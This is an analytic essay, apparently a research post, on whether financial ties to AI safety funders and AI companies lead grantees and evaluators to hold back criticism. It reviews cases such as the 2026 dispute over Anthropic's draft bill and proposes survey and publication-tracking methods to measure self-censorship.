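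Chen asked people in the field how likely it was that the leading AI companies would lose about 80% of their value within two years. One person reported that Claude put the chance at 10%, but said their own guess would have been higher. A funder with half its assets in AI shares would lose 40% of its assets in an 80% crash. If it cut all its grants in proportion, an evaluator that got 60% of its budget from that funder would lose 24% of its budget.

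Another of Chen's respondents thought this might be fine, because money for AI safety is worth less if AI has stalled. That argument works well if the whole industry slows down, but less well if shares crash because a model has caused a serious accident, since outside investigators would then have less money for a larger workload.

This dependence gives an evaluator only a weak reason to protect a company's share price. Bass argued that METR can't risk disrupting the growth of Good Ventures' stake in Anthropic, and described METR as being on Anthropic's payroll. Suppose a damning report cut Anthropic's share price by 5%. By Bass's figure for the stake, Good Ventures would lose $385 million, more than the $351 million that Coefficient Giving counted as its AI safety giving in 2025. But the foundation would spread that loss over many years and all its grantees, so little of it would fall on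 the evaluator that wrote the report, which has much more to fear from losing its own grant.

Redwood also has more to fear from losing access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose Redwood for the investigation and could choose someone else next time. Redwood's funder, Good Ventures, has invested in OpenAI's main rival, so its shares would if anything encourage harshness. An evaluator that goes easy on a company may therefore be protecting its relationship with that company rather than trying to please its donors.

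### Claims that advocates held back

The most direct claim about Anthropic is the second-hand complaint on LessWrong, mentioned earlier, that Open Philanthropy had made public advocacy harder because of fears of harming Anthropic. The commenter called it anecdotal and didn't identify the people, the policies or any occasion on which someone dropped a campaign. It isn't clear whether Open Philanthropy was afraid and discouraged advocates, or the advocates were afraid and held back on their own. The commenter also asked for specific cases, which suggests they didn't have a good one. Elmore's account of people's fear of opposing AI companies doesn't name a case either.

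Most of the LessWrong comment was about which groups funders chose to support, not self-censorship. The commenter believed that groups close to Open Philanthropy preferred to work with AI companies and national security officials, and that few funders supported groups that tried to restrict dangerous AI development.

The author also credited Tallinn's grants with supporting some of the groups that want restrictions. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round, so one of the company's most important early backers seems to be funding some of the strongest opposition to companies like it. This would be surprising if a funder's shares in AI companies reliably discouraged its grantees from criticizing those companies.

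### The 2026 dispute over Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, many people in AI safety could have gone easy on Anthropic, but some of the best known criticized it. On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft of an AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, described its main provisions. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court first. Outside evaluators would check the companies' models and could be paid by those companies, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

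In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) wrote that the bill read as if Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of its safety concerns, and called its rigidity "indefensible". Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, warned that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits, because the bill set no standards for them. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, criticized it for replacing state laws with federal rules that couldn't adapt.

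This criticism counts against the self-censorship claim only if the critics depend on donors with ties to Anthropic. For some of them, the coverage of the dispute doesn't show whether they do. But Hashim writes for Transformer, a publication of the Tarbell Center, which supports journalism about AI. Bass's post describes the Tarbell Center as part of a network that can't risk hurting Anthropic because they share the same money. About a month later, a Tarbell publication attacked Anthropic's bill in a headline.

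Mowshowitz is another useful case because he has evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Tallinn, and for Lightcone Commons, which distributes money from both Tallinn and Moskovitz. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) rejected Anthropic's explanation of the bill point by point. However, he is a writer with a large audience and could probably manage without either fund.

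Some of the criticism covered OpenAI as well. On October 8, Transformer published an appeal in which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio urged people who prioritize safety to leave the leading AI companies. Investors in those companies would probably strongly dislike this advice. LawZero, the safety nonprofit that Bengio founded in 2025, started with money from donors including Tallinn and Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser has also published a list of grantees that criticize the companies.

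These cases show that financial ties to Anthropic don't prevent harsh criticism of it, but they are weaker evidence of how much criticism is missing. Criticizing the company during the dispute over the bill was easy, because a critic who joined many others was unlikely to stand out to a funder. Publishing an unwelcome technical finding alone, about a model that the company has let you study, is probably harder. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the methods behind an Anthropic risk report in October but agreed that the risk was low. An outsider can't tell from this whether METR was being tactful or simply thought the risk was low.

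In response to the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Calvin then published a list of nine complaints about Anthropic's recent conduct, including its very large computing deals, its weaker safety commitments and a letter to Congress that it later walked back.

Dario Amodei replied at length. He admitted that Anthropic could have handled some of these matters better, defended its handling of others, and listed costly steps it had taken for safety. He also called himself a fan of Calvin's investigative work and wrote that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size didn't get "harshly criticized basically every day".

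Amodei's reply matters to grantees because he is one of the seven founders who have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. The reply is some evidence that criticizing Anthropic won't count against people who apply for his money. But praising a critic in public is easy, and he hasn't yet had to decide whether to fund one. He may not be able to give away most of his shares until late 2027. After that, outsiders could easily notice grants to Anthropic's critics but might never hear about the critics he turned down.

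## Measuring self-censorship with surveys

A survey that directly asks grantees whether they have kept quiet about a funder for fear of losing money may undercount those who have, because people who are afraid to criticize a funder may also be afraid to admit it.

Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) argue in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* that a sensitive question distorts people's answers only if they have someone in mind who might judge or punish them and think this person could learn or guess their answer. They must also think they know which answer the person wants and expect to suffer for giving a different one. Grantees could easily meet all these conditions. No funder wants to hear that its grantees are scared of it, and leaving names off the form may not reassure people in a small field, where a job title, a city and a main funder can identify one person. FIRE, a free speech group,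 surveyed 6,269 American professors, and its *College faculty are more likely to self-censor now than at the height* (2024) reports that some of them did not feel safe even with anonymity.

A direct question can still give a rough minimum for the share of respondents who self-censor. If 20% admit to holding back, the true share is probably at least that high, unless people with a grievance exaggerate.

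Direct questions are also useful for comparisons. In Ithaka S+R's *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers*, 20% of researchers said they had avoided certain topics because of state laws and policies. The share was 29% in states with laws about "divisive concepts". If people in both groups underreport by the same amount, the gap between them is accurate. A survey could similarly compare grantees who depend on one funder with people who don't need its money. But the dependent grantees would probably be more afraid to answer honestly, so the survey would understate the gap.

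Surveys can also compare self-censorship over time. About 35% of the professors in FIRE's survey said they had toned down their writing to avoid controversy, compared with 9% of social scientists who answered the same question in the 1950s, according to Diverse: Issues In Higher Education's *Report a growing number of faculty feel censored*. Some of that rise could reflect differences in discipline between the two groups.

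### Scientists who feared for their grants

The closest well-documented parallel to the complaint about AI safety funders comes from American public health. In July 2003, the House of Representatives came within two votes of canceling five grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), four of them for research on sexual behavior. That October, a congressional staffer accidentally sent the NIH a list of more than 250 grants, mostly on sex and drug use. A conservative lobbying group later said it had written the list. The NIH reviewed the grants and defended all of them, and nobody lost funding.

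Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, interviewed 30 of the researchers two to three years later and then sent a survey to all 162 whose grants had come under attack, of whom 82 (51%) replied. Among respondents, 51% said they now removed "red flag" words from the titles and abstracts of their NIH applications. One wrote, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". Another 24% described changing more than wording, with 17% having dropped studies or not renewed them and 7% having reframed studies to make them less politically sensitive. Four people changed careers, including one who left the country and one who left academic research.

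About 42 respondents had removed words. If none of the 80 researchers who didn't reply had done so, the true share was 26%, and if all of them had, it was 75%. Three people told Kempner they wouldn't take part because they feared that someone would subpoena the data, while eight were openly enthusiastic about the study. Kempner also cautioned that respondents were recalling events from years earlier and that the study couldn't prove the controversy had caused their behavior.

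Most respondents (71%) agreed that the controversy had created a chilling effect, but only 34% thought it had made them personally less likely to get NIH money. Kempner's explanation was that self-censoring had made them feel safe. A survey of AI safety grantees could have the same problem. A director who never criticizes funders may honestly report no fear of losing a grant, so the survey has to cover what people did as well as what they fear. Kempner did ask about fear, in a question on whether the NIH might pull the respondent's funding, with four answers from "Yes, definitely" to "Definitely not" (shown in slides posted online by COSSA, a social science association, in 2015).

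These researchers mostly disguised or changed their work, whereas the complaint in AI safety is mainly about withheld criticism. They resemble a think tank that avoids working with conservatives more than a grantee who decides not to publish a critical post. The threat also came from politicians, and NIH staff often advised the researchers on what to delete. Still, the study shows that people can change their behavior to protect their funding even when their funder has publicly taken their side and cut none of it.

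A survey by Arizona State University's SciOPS project found similar behavior after the second Trump administration took office. *US Researchers Say Trump's Attack On Science Has Resulted In Self-Censorship*, which two of the researchers wrote for The Conversation in May 2026, describes responses from 280 scientists at 131 universities. Since January 2025, out of concern for their work or careers, 55% said they had reviewed or adjusted keywords in proposals, almost half had reframed topics, more than a third had abandoned plans for at least one topic, and 43% had warned students or collaborators to be careful about what they said publicly.

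With 280 respondents, the sampling error is about plus or minus six percentage points. The article gives no response rate, so the error from people who didn't answer could be larger than that. Unlike Kempner's researchers, just over half of these scientists had seen their funding fall, which may be why more of them gave up on topics.

### List experiments

In a list experiment, respondents say how many statements on a list are true of them but not which ones. Suppose 200 grantees agree to take part. A random half of them see the first four of these statements about the past 12 months, and the other half see all five:

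1. I attended a conference on AI safety.
2. I changed jobs.
3. I worked mostly from home.
4. I worked mostly in an office.
5. I kept a criticism of an AI safety funder out of public because I was afraid of losing funding.

Because the lists are assigned at random, the first four statements should be true of about as many people in each half. Any difference between the two averages should therefore come from the fifth statement. If the average is 2.1 for the short list and 2.4 for the long one, the difference is 0.3, so an estimated 30% of grantees have held back.

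A respondent's answer reveals that the fifth statement is true for them only if they count every statement on the long list. The third and fourth statements prevent this because nobody can work both mostly from home and mostly in an office.

However, the estimate is very imprecise. If the counts in each group of 100 have a standard deviation of 1, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(1/100 + 1/100), or about 0.28. That is 28 percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from 2% to 58%.

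List experiments are less precise than direct questions because only half the sample sees the sensitive statement, and because the other statements, about things like conferences and job changes, add noise to the counts. Blair and colleagues calculate that a typical list experiment would need 28,000 people to be as precise as a direct question put to 2,000. Researchers can roughly halve the variance by giving everyone two lists and adding the sensitive statement to the first list for half of them and to the second for the rest.

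### Randomized response

Randomized response protects people by making some of them give an answer regardless of whether it's true. In the "forced" version, each respondent rolls a die where nobody else can see it. Anyone who rolls a 1 must answer yes, and anyone who rolls a 6 must answer no. Everyone else answers honestly. A funder that saw a grantee's yes couldn't be sure whether it was honest or forced.

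Researchers can't tell which answers are honest, but they know how many forced answers to expect. Suppose 40% of respondents say yes. About one sixth of all respondents, or 16.7%, had to say yes because of the die. The remaining 23.3% who said yes were among the two thirds who answered honestly, so the estimated true share is 23.3% / 66.7%, or 35%.

The general formula, which Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, set out, is

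true share = (observed yes − forced yes) / (1 − forced yes − forced no).

With 200 respondents, the margin of error on the observed 40% is 6.8 points. Dividing by two thirds raises it to 10.2 points, so the true share is probably between 25% and 45%. The list experiment has a much wider margin of error with the same number of respondents.

The die only partly protects grantees' privacy. If 35% of grantees have held back, someone who answers yes has a 73% chance of being one of them, and someone who answers no has a 10% chance. A grantee who works this out might say no whatever the die shows. More forced answers would protect grantees better but widen the margin of error.

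### Tests against known answers

Researchers can check these methods only when they know the truth from another source. For *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro used a 2011 Mississippi referendum on declaring that life begins at conception. In the 19 counties they studied, 65% of voters had rejected the measure, which was embarrassing to admit there. They telephoned 2,655 people who had voted in the election. When asked directly, only about 30% said they had voted no, and almost 20% said they didn't know or refused to answer.

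The indirect methods came closer. On average across the counties, and excluding people who didn't answer, the direct question understated the no vote by 24 percentage points, and the list experiment understated it by 15. Randomized response, which used a coin instead of a die, was off by only 4 points. But people may not have followed its instructions. When interviewers asked about a practice toss, 65% of those who answered said it had come up heads. If the extra heads came from people who never tossed the coin, the randomized response estimate for the whole sample falls to about 55%, still closer to the truth than the direct question. The list experiment also failed a statistical check of its assumptions.

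Höglinger and Jann got much worse results from an online survey of 6,505 people, who could win $2 by cheating in a dice game. In the version where nobody could catch them, about a quarter cheated. Only 10% of the cheaters admitted it when asked directly, and forced randomized response did no better. In another version, where the survey could record the roll, forced randomized response gave an estimate slightly below zero, which is impossible, probably because some people said no when the instructions told them to say yes.

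The same study tested the crosswise model, in which people say only whether their answers to a sensitive question and a harmless one are the same. Nearly 30% of cheaters effectively confessed this way, but so did about 11% of people who hadn't cheated. With that error rate, a survey could show one in nine grantees self-censoring when none were. Researchers disagree about whether careless answers explain the method's high estimates, and *More than random responding* (Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch, 2022) defends the method as valid.

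Rosenfeld and colleagues knew only the vote totals, so errors in opposite directions could have canceled out. Höglinger and Jann could estimate how cheaters and honest players answered separately, which is a stricter test. However, their respondents were anonymous online workers with two dollars at stake, while the Mississippi voters had to answer a stranger on the phone. Neither situation closely resembles that of a researcher worried about the next three years' salary.

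### How large a survey the field would allow

The precision of a survey depends on how many people answer it, and AI safety is a small field. If the field has 3,000 people, an assumed figure, surveying all of them would yield about 1,530 replies at Kempner's response rate, but only 117 at the 3.9% that Ithaka S+R's *Perceptions of academic freedom in teaching* reports for a national survey of instructors. The table gives approximate margins of error, using the same assumptions as the two worked examples.

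| Method | 200 replies | 600 replies | 1,500 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 7 points | 4 points | 2 points |
| Forced randomized response | 10 points | 6 points | 4 points |
| Two-list experiment | 20 points | 11 points | 7 points |
| Single list experiment | 28 points | 16 points | 10 points |

Direct questions give more precise estimates than list experiments, but the estimates may be biased, so the choice between the two methods depends on how many people would lie. Blair and colleagues compared 264 list experiments with direct questions on the same topics and found that the results usually differed by less than 10 percentage points. Attitudes to authoritarian governments are perhaps the closest comparison to grantees' attitudes to a powerful funder. People underreported criticism of those governments by about 8 points and overreported support by about 14.

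By their formula, a list experiment with 200 people is better than a direct question only if dishonest answers distort the direct result by more than about 12 percentage points. With 600 people, the threshold is about 7 points. In a field this small, a list experiment is therefore probably a poor choice unless fear is severe. It would be even worse for comparing grantees of different funders, because even with 2,000 respondents it could reliably detect only differences of more than 20 points.

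A better plan would be to use randomized response first and then ask the same question directly. Rosenfeld and colleagues always put the direct question last because, in a trial run, people refused the indirect questions more often when the direct one came first. If the two estimates were close, the direct one would be more believable. A much higher figure from randomized response would suggest that people were hiding something or were confused by the die. To find out which, the researchers could include a harmless question whose true answer they know, such as whether the respondent has ever had a grant from a fund that doesn't exist. The respondent should also roll a real die, since a website could record a digital roll.

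None of this corrects for people who don't reply. If 600 of 3,000 people answered honestly and 180 of them (30%) said they had held back, the share for the whole field could be anywhere from 6% to 86%, depending on how many of the other 2,400 had also held back. Persuading another few hundred people to answer would probably help more than writing a cleverer question.

### What to ask

FIRE (2024) asked professors how often they had felt unable to express an opinion because of how colleagues, students or administrators would respond. Replacing those groups with "funders" would give a usable question, but it would count some people who were only being polite. The following questions would separate fear from other reasons for silence:

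1. In the past 12 months, have you had a criticism of an AI safety funder that you thought was worth making in public?
2. If so, did you keep any such criticism out of public?
3. Would you have published it if you had been certain that this could not affect your funding or your job?
4. Did you tell the funder about it privately?
5. Imagine that 100 grantees like you each published a criticism of their main funder. How many would lose funding they would otherwise have kept?

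People who agree with their funder would answer no to the first question. Someone who kept quiet out of tact or lack of time would answer no to the third, while someone who was afraid would answer yes. The fourth shows whether private complaints make up for missing public ones, and the fifth measures how much risk grantees think speaking adds. For randomized response, the survey could turn the fifth statement in the list experiment into a question. To cover fear of offending funders who own shares in AI companies, it could repeat the first three questions, asking instead about criticism of those companies.

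A related informal survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How much pressure do you feel against externally expressing*, asked people to rate the pressure not to publicly disagree with their manager or organization, on a five-step scale from none to extreme. It didn't ask about fear of funders. The only answer in the post is from its author, who reported mild pressure and no trouble renewing a contract. The form had optional spaces for people's names, employers and managers, and anyone could read the responses, so frightened people had little reason to fill it in. One commenter at first misread the question by missing the word "externally", the kind of mistake that a trial run can catch.

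Rethink Priorities surveyed the effective altruism community around the start of 2024. Longterm Wiki's summary of the survey covers satisfaction, engagement and demand for reform, but mentions no question about fear of funders.

### Who could run it

Rethink Priorities has the experience to run such a survey, but Open Philanthropy has been one of its funders, and some respondents would worry about that. A researcher's complaint about Rethink Priorities prompted the forum survey. He said its managers had told him off for emailing Open Philanthropy that effective altruists shouldn't fund many researchers on wild animal welfare. One of the organization's chief executives publicly explained its policy on sharing such views, but a grantee still might not want to tell Rethink Priorities what they really thought of Open Philanthropy.

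A university survey center that has never taken AI safety money would be more credible. Funders could still pay for the work if they paid in full beforehand, never saw individual answers and had no say over publication. The center should publish its questions and analysis plan before it starts. It should also delete the link between names and answers as soon as it can, since a promise of confidentiality wasn't enough for the three researchers in Kempner's study who feared a subpoena.

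The center would also need a list of people to invite. Coefficient Giving could supply much of that list, but an invitation based on the largest funder's records might frighten the people the center most needs to hear from. The center could instead build its own list from public grant records and staff pages. Those would leave out many rejected applicants, so it would have to reach them another way, perhaps through an open invitation whose results it reported separately.

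## Inferring self-censorship from what people publish

Researchers can also look for self-censorship by tracking what people publish when their funding changes, rather than by asking them about it. A grantee who sincerely agrees with a funder will probably still agree after the money stops, while one who was holding back criticism has less reason to stay quiet and may start publishing it. Economists have used similar before-and-after comparisons to study company donations to nonprofits and the influence of eminent scientists.

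### What nonprofits tell regulators after a donation

Before US federal agencies finalize a regulation, they generally have to publish a draft and consider the public's comments on it. Both companies and nonprofits comment, and officials may trust nonprofits more because they have no obvious profit at stake. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021), in *Hall of Mirrors*, tested whether a company's donation changes what a nonprofit tells officials. They matched comments from 2003 to 2016 with tax records of donations by large American companies' foundations. Their data covered 892 companies and about 11,000 nonprofits.

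Companies often give to nonprofits that already share their interests. A drug company may support health charities, for example, and both may comment on health regulations even without a donation. Bertrand and colleagues therefore compared each pair of a company and a nonprofit with the same pair in other years. In an average year, 0.175% of possible pairs commented on the same regulation. This chance was 76% higher when the company had donated to the nonprofit that year or the year before, or 46% higher after they allowed for how active each company and nonprofit was that year. In this stricter test, donations made the year after the comments were not linked to a higher chance, so companies don't seem to have been rewarding nonprofits for comments they had already made.

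The evidence that donations changed what the nonprofits said is weaker. Bertrand and colleagues used software to measure how similarly two comments were worded. After a donation, the donor's and the nonprofit's comments were more alike by 6.1% of a standard deviation, a small difference that could be due to chance.

Bertrand and colleagues considered two explanations. Nonprofits might be selling their comments, which would be preference falsification if they didn't believe what they wrote. Or companies might be finding nonprofits that already agree with them about an upcoming regulation and paying for the staff time to comment, which would be selection. Comparing each company-nonprofit pair with itself over time rules out long-standing agreement as the explanation. It doesn't rule out companies donating just when the two happen to agree, although that would take very precise targeting. In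 a 2018 draft, they concluded that companies use grants "to induce" favorable comments, but in the published version they call the evidence "circumstantial".

The main measures in *Hall of Mirrors* also can't detect silence, because a nonprofit that drops a critical comment to protect a grant leaves nothing to count. Its best evidence of silence comes from individual cases. Save the Children had campaigned for soda taxes in several states, but stopped in 2010, the year after it received more than $5 million from Coca-Cola and PepsiCo. The St. Louis branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organization, lost its regular donations from the coal company Peabody after opposing fossil fuel interests in comments to the Environmental Protection Agency. According to the NAACP, Peabody replied, "We only give money to our friends."

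Peabody's reply is direct evidence of retaliation, and nobody has produced evidence like it about an AI safety funder. But Peabody was protecting its product. These cases also became public because journalists, campaigners or courts uncovered them, so they don't show how often donors behave this way.

### What outsiders publish after a leading scientist dies

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied what happens to a field when a powerful scientist dies. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at a median age of 61. They used software that groups papers by topic to find 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked, and compared those subfields with 31,142 similar ones whose eminent scientists were still alive.

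After a star died, their former coauthors published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, relative to the comparison subfields. Scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more. The two sets of subfields had followed similar paths before the deaths, so the deaths probably caused the change. Most of the growth came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. The number of their papers that ranked in the top 1% by citations rose by about 38%, while the number of little-cited papers didn't rise.

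Few of the stars had been in a position to keep anyone out. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that judge National Institutes of Health grant applications, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues inferred that the prospect of challenging a star had been enough to deter outsiders, which would resemble a chilling effect without retaliation.

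A star's coauthors may also have mattered. The subfields of more eminent stars grew by about 14% if few or none of their coauthors had sat on these panels, but showed no clear growth if more had. Azoulay and colleagues caution that this is only a correlation.

A funder's selection of people who agree with it can't easily explain these results, because the stars hadn't chosen the outsiders. But the outsiders may have stayed away for reasons other than fear, such as expecting the star to beat them to any discovery or thinking that the subfield had no room for them. They also didn't publish more papers overall after the deaths, so they were probably moving from other topics rather than releasing work they had been hiding. Azoulay and colleagues also counted papers rather than criticism. The additional papers tackled the subfield's main questions with ideas from outside it, but they don't seem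 to have radically disrupted it.

In the study, the outsiders' share of the work kept growing for years, so a test of AI safety grantees that covers only a few months could miss most of the effect. People who lose a powerful patron may also publish less overall, so researchers should count a group's total output as well as its criticism.

### A test around the June 2024 exit

Good Ventures' 2024 exit suits such a test because it cut off whole areas of work at once. Most of the groups that lost funding lost it because of their subject, not because of anything they had said about the funder.

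The first group in the test would be organizations that worked mainly in the areas Good Ventures left. Researchers would have to identify these areas from grantees' accounts and readers' lists, such as a comment on *Linkpost An update from Good Ventures* that names wild animals, invertebrates, digital minds and gene editing. The second group would be organizations that received Good Ventures money in the same years and could still get it. Researchers would match the second group to the first by size, age and how much they usually publish.

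Rethink Priorities lost funding for only some of its work, so researchers should analyze it separately. Lightcone belongs in the first group, but Habryka alone could account for much of that group's criticism, so researchers should run the analysis with and without him. Because most of the other organizations in the first group work on animals, the test would show more about dependence on Good Ventures than about AI safety in particular.

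Researchers would then collect what the staff of both groups had said publicly about funders on forums, blogs, podcasts and their own websites. Two people would read each item with names and dates removed, and count it as criticism if its author called a funder's decision, strategy or conduct wrong or harmful. "We were sad to lose this grant" wouldn't count, but "the funder never looked at the evidence" would. They would also score how harsh each item is, because frightened people may soften their criticism instead of dropping it. Counting each author at most once a quarter would stop one long argument from dominating the results.

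An analysis of what grantees publish should exclude April to June 2024, because Good Ventures had told the affected grantees about its exit before announcing it on June 14. It should also exclude the forum thread about the announcement, which gave people an unusual occasion to complain.

Suppose the results looked like this:

| Group | Critical items per quarter before the exit | Critical items per quarter after | Change |
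|---|---|---|---|
| Lost funding | 2 | 5 | +3 |
| Kept funding | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| Difference | | | 2 |

Groups that kept their funding also published one more critical item a quarter than before, perhaps because everyone was arguing about funders more. Subtracting that increase leaves two extra items a quarter among the groups that lost funding. This assumes that criticism from both sets of groups would have changed by the same amount if none had lost funding, which is more believable if their criticism rose and fell together in earlier years.

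The exit may also have frightened the groups that kept their funding. Without the exit, those groups might also have gone from two items to five. The difference would still be two, but it would be due to new fear among the groups that could still lose a grant rather than new freedom among the others. Adding a third group that never depended on Good Ventures, such as researchers on university salaries, would help distinguish between these explanations.

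A difference of two items could also be due to chance. If the items are independent of each other, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √((2 + 5 + 2 + 3) / *n*), where *n* is the number of quarters on each side of the exit. Only five full quarters passed between the exit and Good Ventures' partial reversal in October 2025, which gives a margin of about 3, so the true difference could be anywhere from −1 to 5. Twelve quarters on each side would bring the margin just below 2. Since one critical post often sets off several others, the real margins would be wider.

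### Fear or grievance

Even a large, precisely measured difference wouldn't prove that the groups had been afraid, because losing money also gives people something to complain about. For example, a director might be happy with Good Ventures until it ends her $1 million grant, then write three angry posts about the exit. She had held nothing back before, but her posts would raise the count as much as three posts from someone who had withheld criticism for years.

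Researchers could reduce this problem by counting only criticism of decisions that funders made long before the exit, such as Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI, which grantees had already had seven years to criticize. Suppose criticism of such old decisions rose from one item a quarter to two among the groups that lost funding and stayed at one among the others. Half of the original difference would remain, and complaints about the exit itself couldn't explain it.

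Anger could still explain some of the criticism, since a person who has just lost a grant may look for the funder's old mistakes or judge them more harshly than before. A private email or unpublished draft from before June 2024 that made the same criticism would be much better evidence that the author had been holding it back.

Another check is to look at groups that the funder turned down but that could apply again. Like the groups in the abandoned areas, they have a grievance, but they could still hurt their chances of future funding. If they criticized the funder as much as the groups in the abandoned areas did, grievance would be the more likely explanation. If they criticized it much less, fear would be the more likely explanation.

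FTX's collapse in November 2022 may allow an even better comparison, because it separated the two motives. Groups that had relied on FTX money had a grievance against FTX but needed Open Philanthropy more than before. If fear matters, they should have become more reluctant to criticize Open Philanthropy than similar groups that had never taken FTX money.

### The 2025 reversal and the Anthropic listing

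In October 2025 Good Ventures reopened its funding to work on digital minds but announced no change for animal welfare. If fear had kept people quiet before the exit, groups working on digital minds should have become more careful again, while the animal groups stayed outspoken. If people had spoken out only from anger that was fading with time, both should have quieted down at a similar rate. The prospect of new money could also make people less angry, so researchers should again look separately at criticism of old decisions. Because so few organizations work on digital minds, one or two outspoken people could decide the result.

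Researchers could use Anthropic's listing in November 2026 to test whether people hold back criticism of an AI company, rather than of a funder. They could compare nonprofits that might seek money from Anthropic's founders and employees with academics and journalists who wouldn't, tracking how much each group criticizes Anthropic and a rival company. Google would be a better rival to use than OpenAI, because some of these nonprofits may also want grants from the OpenAI Foundation.

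Suppose the nonprofits' criticism of Anthropic fell from ten items a quarter to six, while their criticism of Google stayed at ten. If the academics and journalists showed no such difference between the two companies, the hope of grants would be a plausible explanation for the drop.

The timing is harder to handle than in the 2024 test. People expected the listing well before it happened, and many employees can't give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so there is no single date when we would expect grantees to have become careful. The dispute over Anthropic's draft bill also produced a burst of criticism in October 2026, which would probably have faded even if Anthropic had never listed its shares. Researchers should therefore start their "before" period at least a year earlier, and they won't have useful results until well into 2027.

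### Signed and anonymous comments

Anonymous comments can be used to look for fear of funders even when nobody's funding has changed. If grantees are afraid of funders, they would probably criticize them more often anonymously than under their own names.

Researchers who compare anonymous and signed comments about funders also need to compare comments about something less risky to criticize, such as organizations that don't make grants, because people are often blunter about everything when they are anonymous. Suppose 30% of anonymous comments about funders are critical, compared with 15% of signed ones, and the figures for the other organizations are 25% and 20%. The gap is 15 percentage points for funders and 5 for the other organizations, so about 10 points may be specific to funders.

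Those 10 points could still reflect who chooses to be anonymous. Some anonymous critics may be rejected applicants or people who never wanted a grant. Comments under well-known pseudonyms should count as signed, since their owners have reputations to protect. Researchers should also use archived copies of each thread, because a forum may later relabel a named account as anonymous, as happened with Moskovitz's comments.

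A randomized experiment would avoid the problem that reviewers choose whether to be anonymous. A university team could invite 200 grantees to review a funder's published strategy, telling a random half that their reviews would be signed and the rest that theirs would be anonymous. Scorers who didn't know which group a reviewer was in would then rate how critical each review was. Because assignment was random, any difference too large to be chance would be due to the names. Some of that difference could reflect politeness rather than fear of losing funding, so the team should also ask for reviews of an organization that doesn't give grants. The most frightened grantees might still decline, since they would have to agree to take part before learning which group they were in.

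### People who leave funded jobs

Researchers could also follow people who leave grant-funded jobs for work that doesn't depend on AI safety funders. They would compare how critical each person's writing was before and after the move, much as Bertrand and colleagues compared each pair with itself. The comparison group would be people who moved from one grant-funded job to another around the same time, since a new job can change how much anyone writes.

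Suppose people who left funded work published an average of one critical item in the two years before they left and four in the two years after, while those who stayed went from one to two. The leavers' average would have risen by two more items than the stayers', which would suggest that the leavers had been holding back.

But people often leave because they have come to disagree with the field's strategy, and they might have become more critical even if they had stayed. If their criticism was already rising in the months before they resigned, disagreement is probably part of the explanation. Researchers could focus on people who left for other reasons, such as the end of a fixed-term fellowship or a partner's move to another city. They could also count only criticism of events that the leavers knew about while still in the job.

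Other problems would make fear look smaller than it is. Someone who moves to an ordinary software company may lose interest in AI safety funders, stop hearing about their decisions or hope to return to the field. People who join an AI company may have new reasons to be discreet. Finding that people became no more critical after leaving would therefore count most strongly against self-censorship if they still wrote often about AI safety and had secure jobs elsewhere.

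## The case that the effect is overstated

The worry about AI safety funders would be overblown if few grantees held back criticism, if those who did overestimated the danger of speaking up, or if the criticism they withheld in public reached funders anyway. Without a proper survey of grantees, both sides have to argue from the public record.

### Funding people who disagree

Luke Muehlhauser gave the fullest defense by a funder's employee in a November 2024 EA Forum post, under the username lukeprog. He wrote that Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with fundamental premises of its work on catastrophic risks, and that its grantees sometimes advocated nearly opposite policies. He also thought that the leading AI companies were creating enormous risks and that people should celebrate and protect whistleblowers. He wrote that several grantees regularly criticized the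 companies in official communications, but that this happened "too infrequently".

Some readers doubted that it happened much, so Muehlhauser later posted examples by staff and grantees that a colleague had collected. Of the 32 links, 29 were to posts on X. The other three were to an open letter, a scorecard of AI companies' safety practices that several grantees had helped to grade, and an essay about Anthropic's research.

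Habryka asked whether two of the writers, Kelsey Piper and Eric Neyman, were grantees or staff. Muehlhauser's colleague rechecked and found that Piper and another writer, Sigal Samuel, didn't belong on the list, because Open Philanthropy had never funded Future Perfect, the Vox section they wrote for. Muehlhauser withdrew both entries and offered a similar post by a grantee, Matt Reardon, instead. He defended including Neyman because Open Philanthropy had funded the Alignment Research Center, where Neyman worked. Without the two withdrawn entries, the original list has 27 posts from 16 accounts.

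This is evidence against the second premise, that grantees believe criticism lowers their chances of funding, or at least evidence that the belief is wrong. Six of the posts came from Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, and Coefficient Giving was still one of FAR.AI's main supporters in 2025. Jacob Hilton, who is also on the list, later joined a public letter with seven demands about OpenAI's restructuring, according to Futurism's *Demand and Deliver*.

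However, the list is decent evidence that grantees can criticize AI companies, but little evidence about whether they can criticize funders such as Open Philanthropy or Moskovitz. One critic on LessWrong argued that Open Philanthropy could easily tolerate attacks on OpenAI because it had no goodwill left there to protect after OpenAI's board tried and failed to remove Sam Altman in 2023. The colleague also picked the examples, so the list doesn't show how many grantees stayed quiet.

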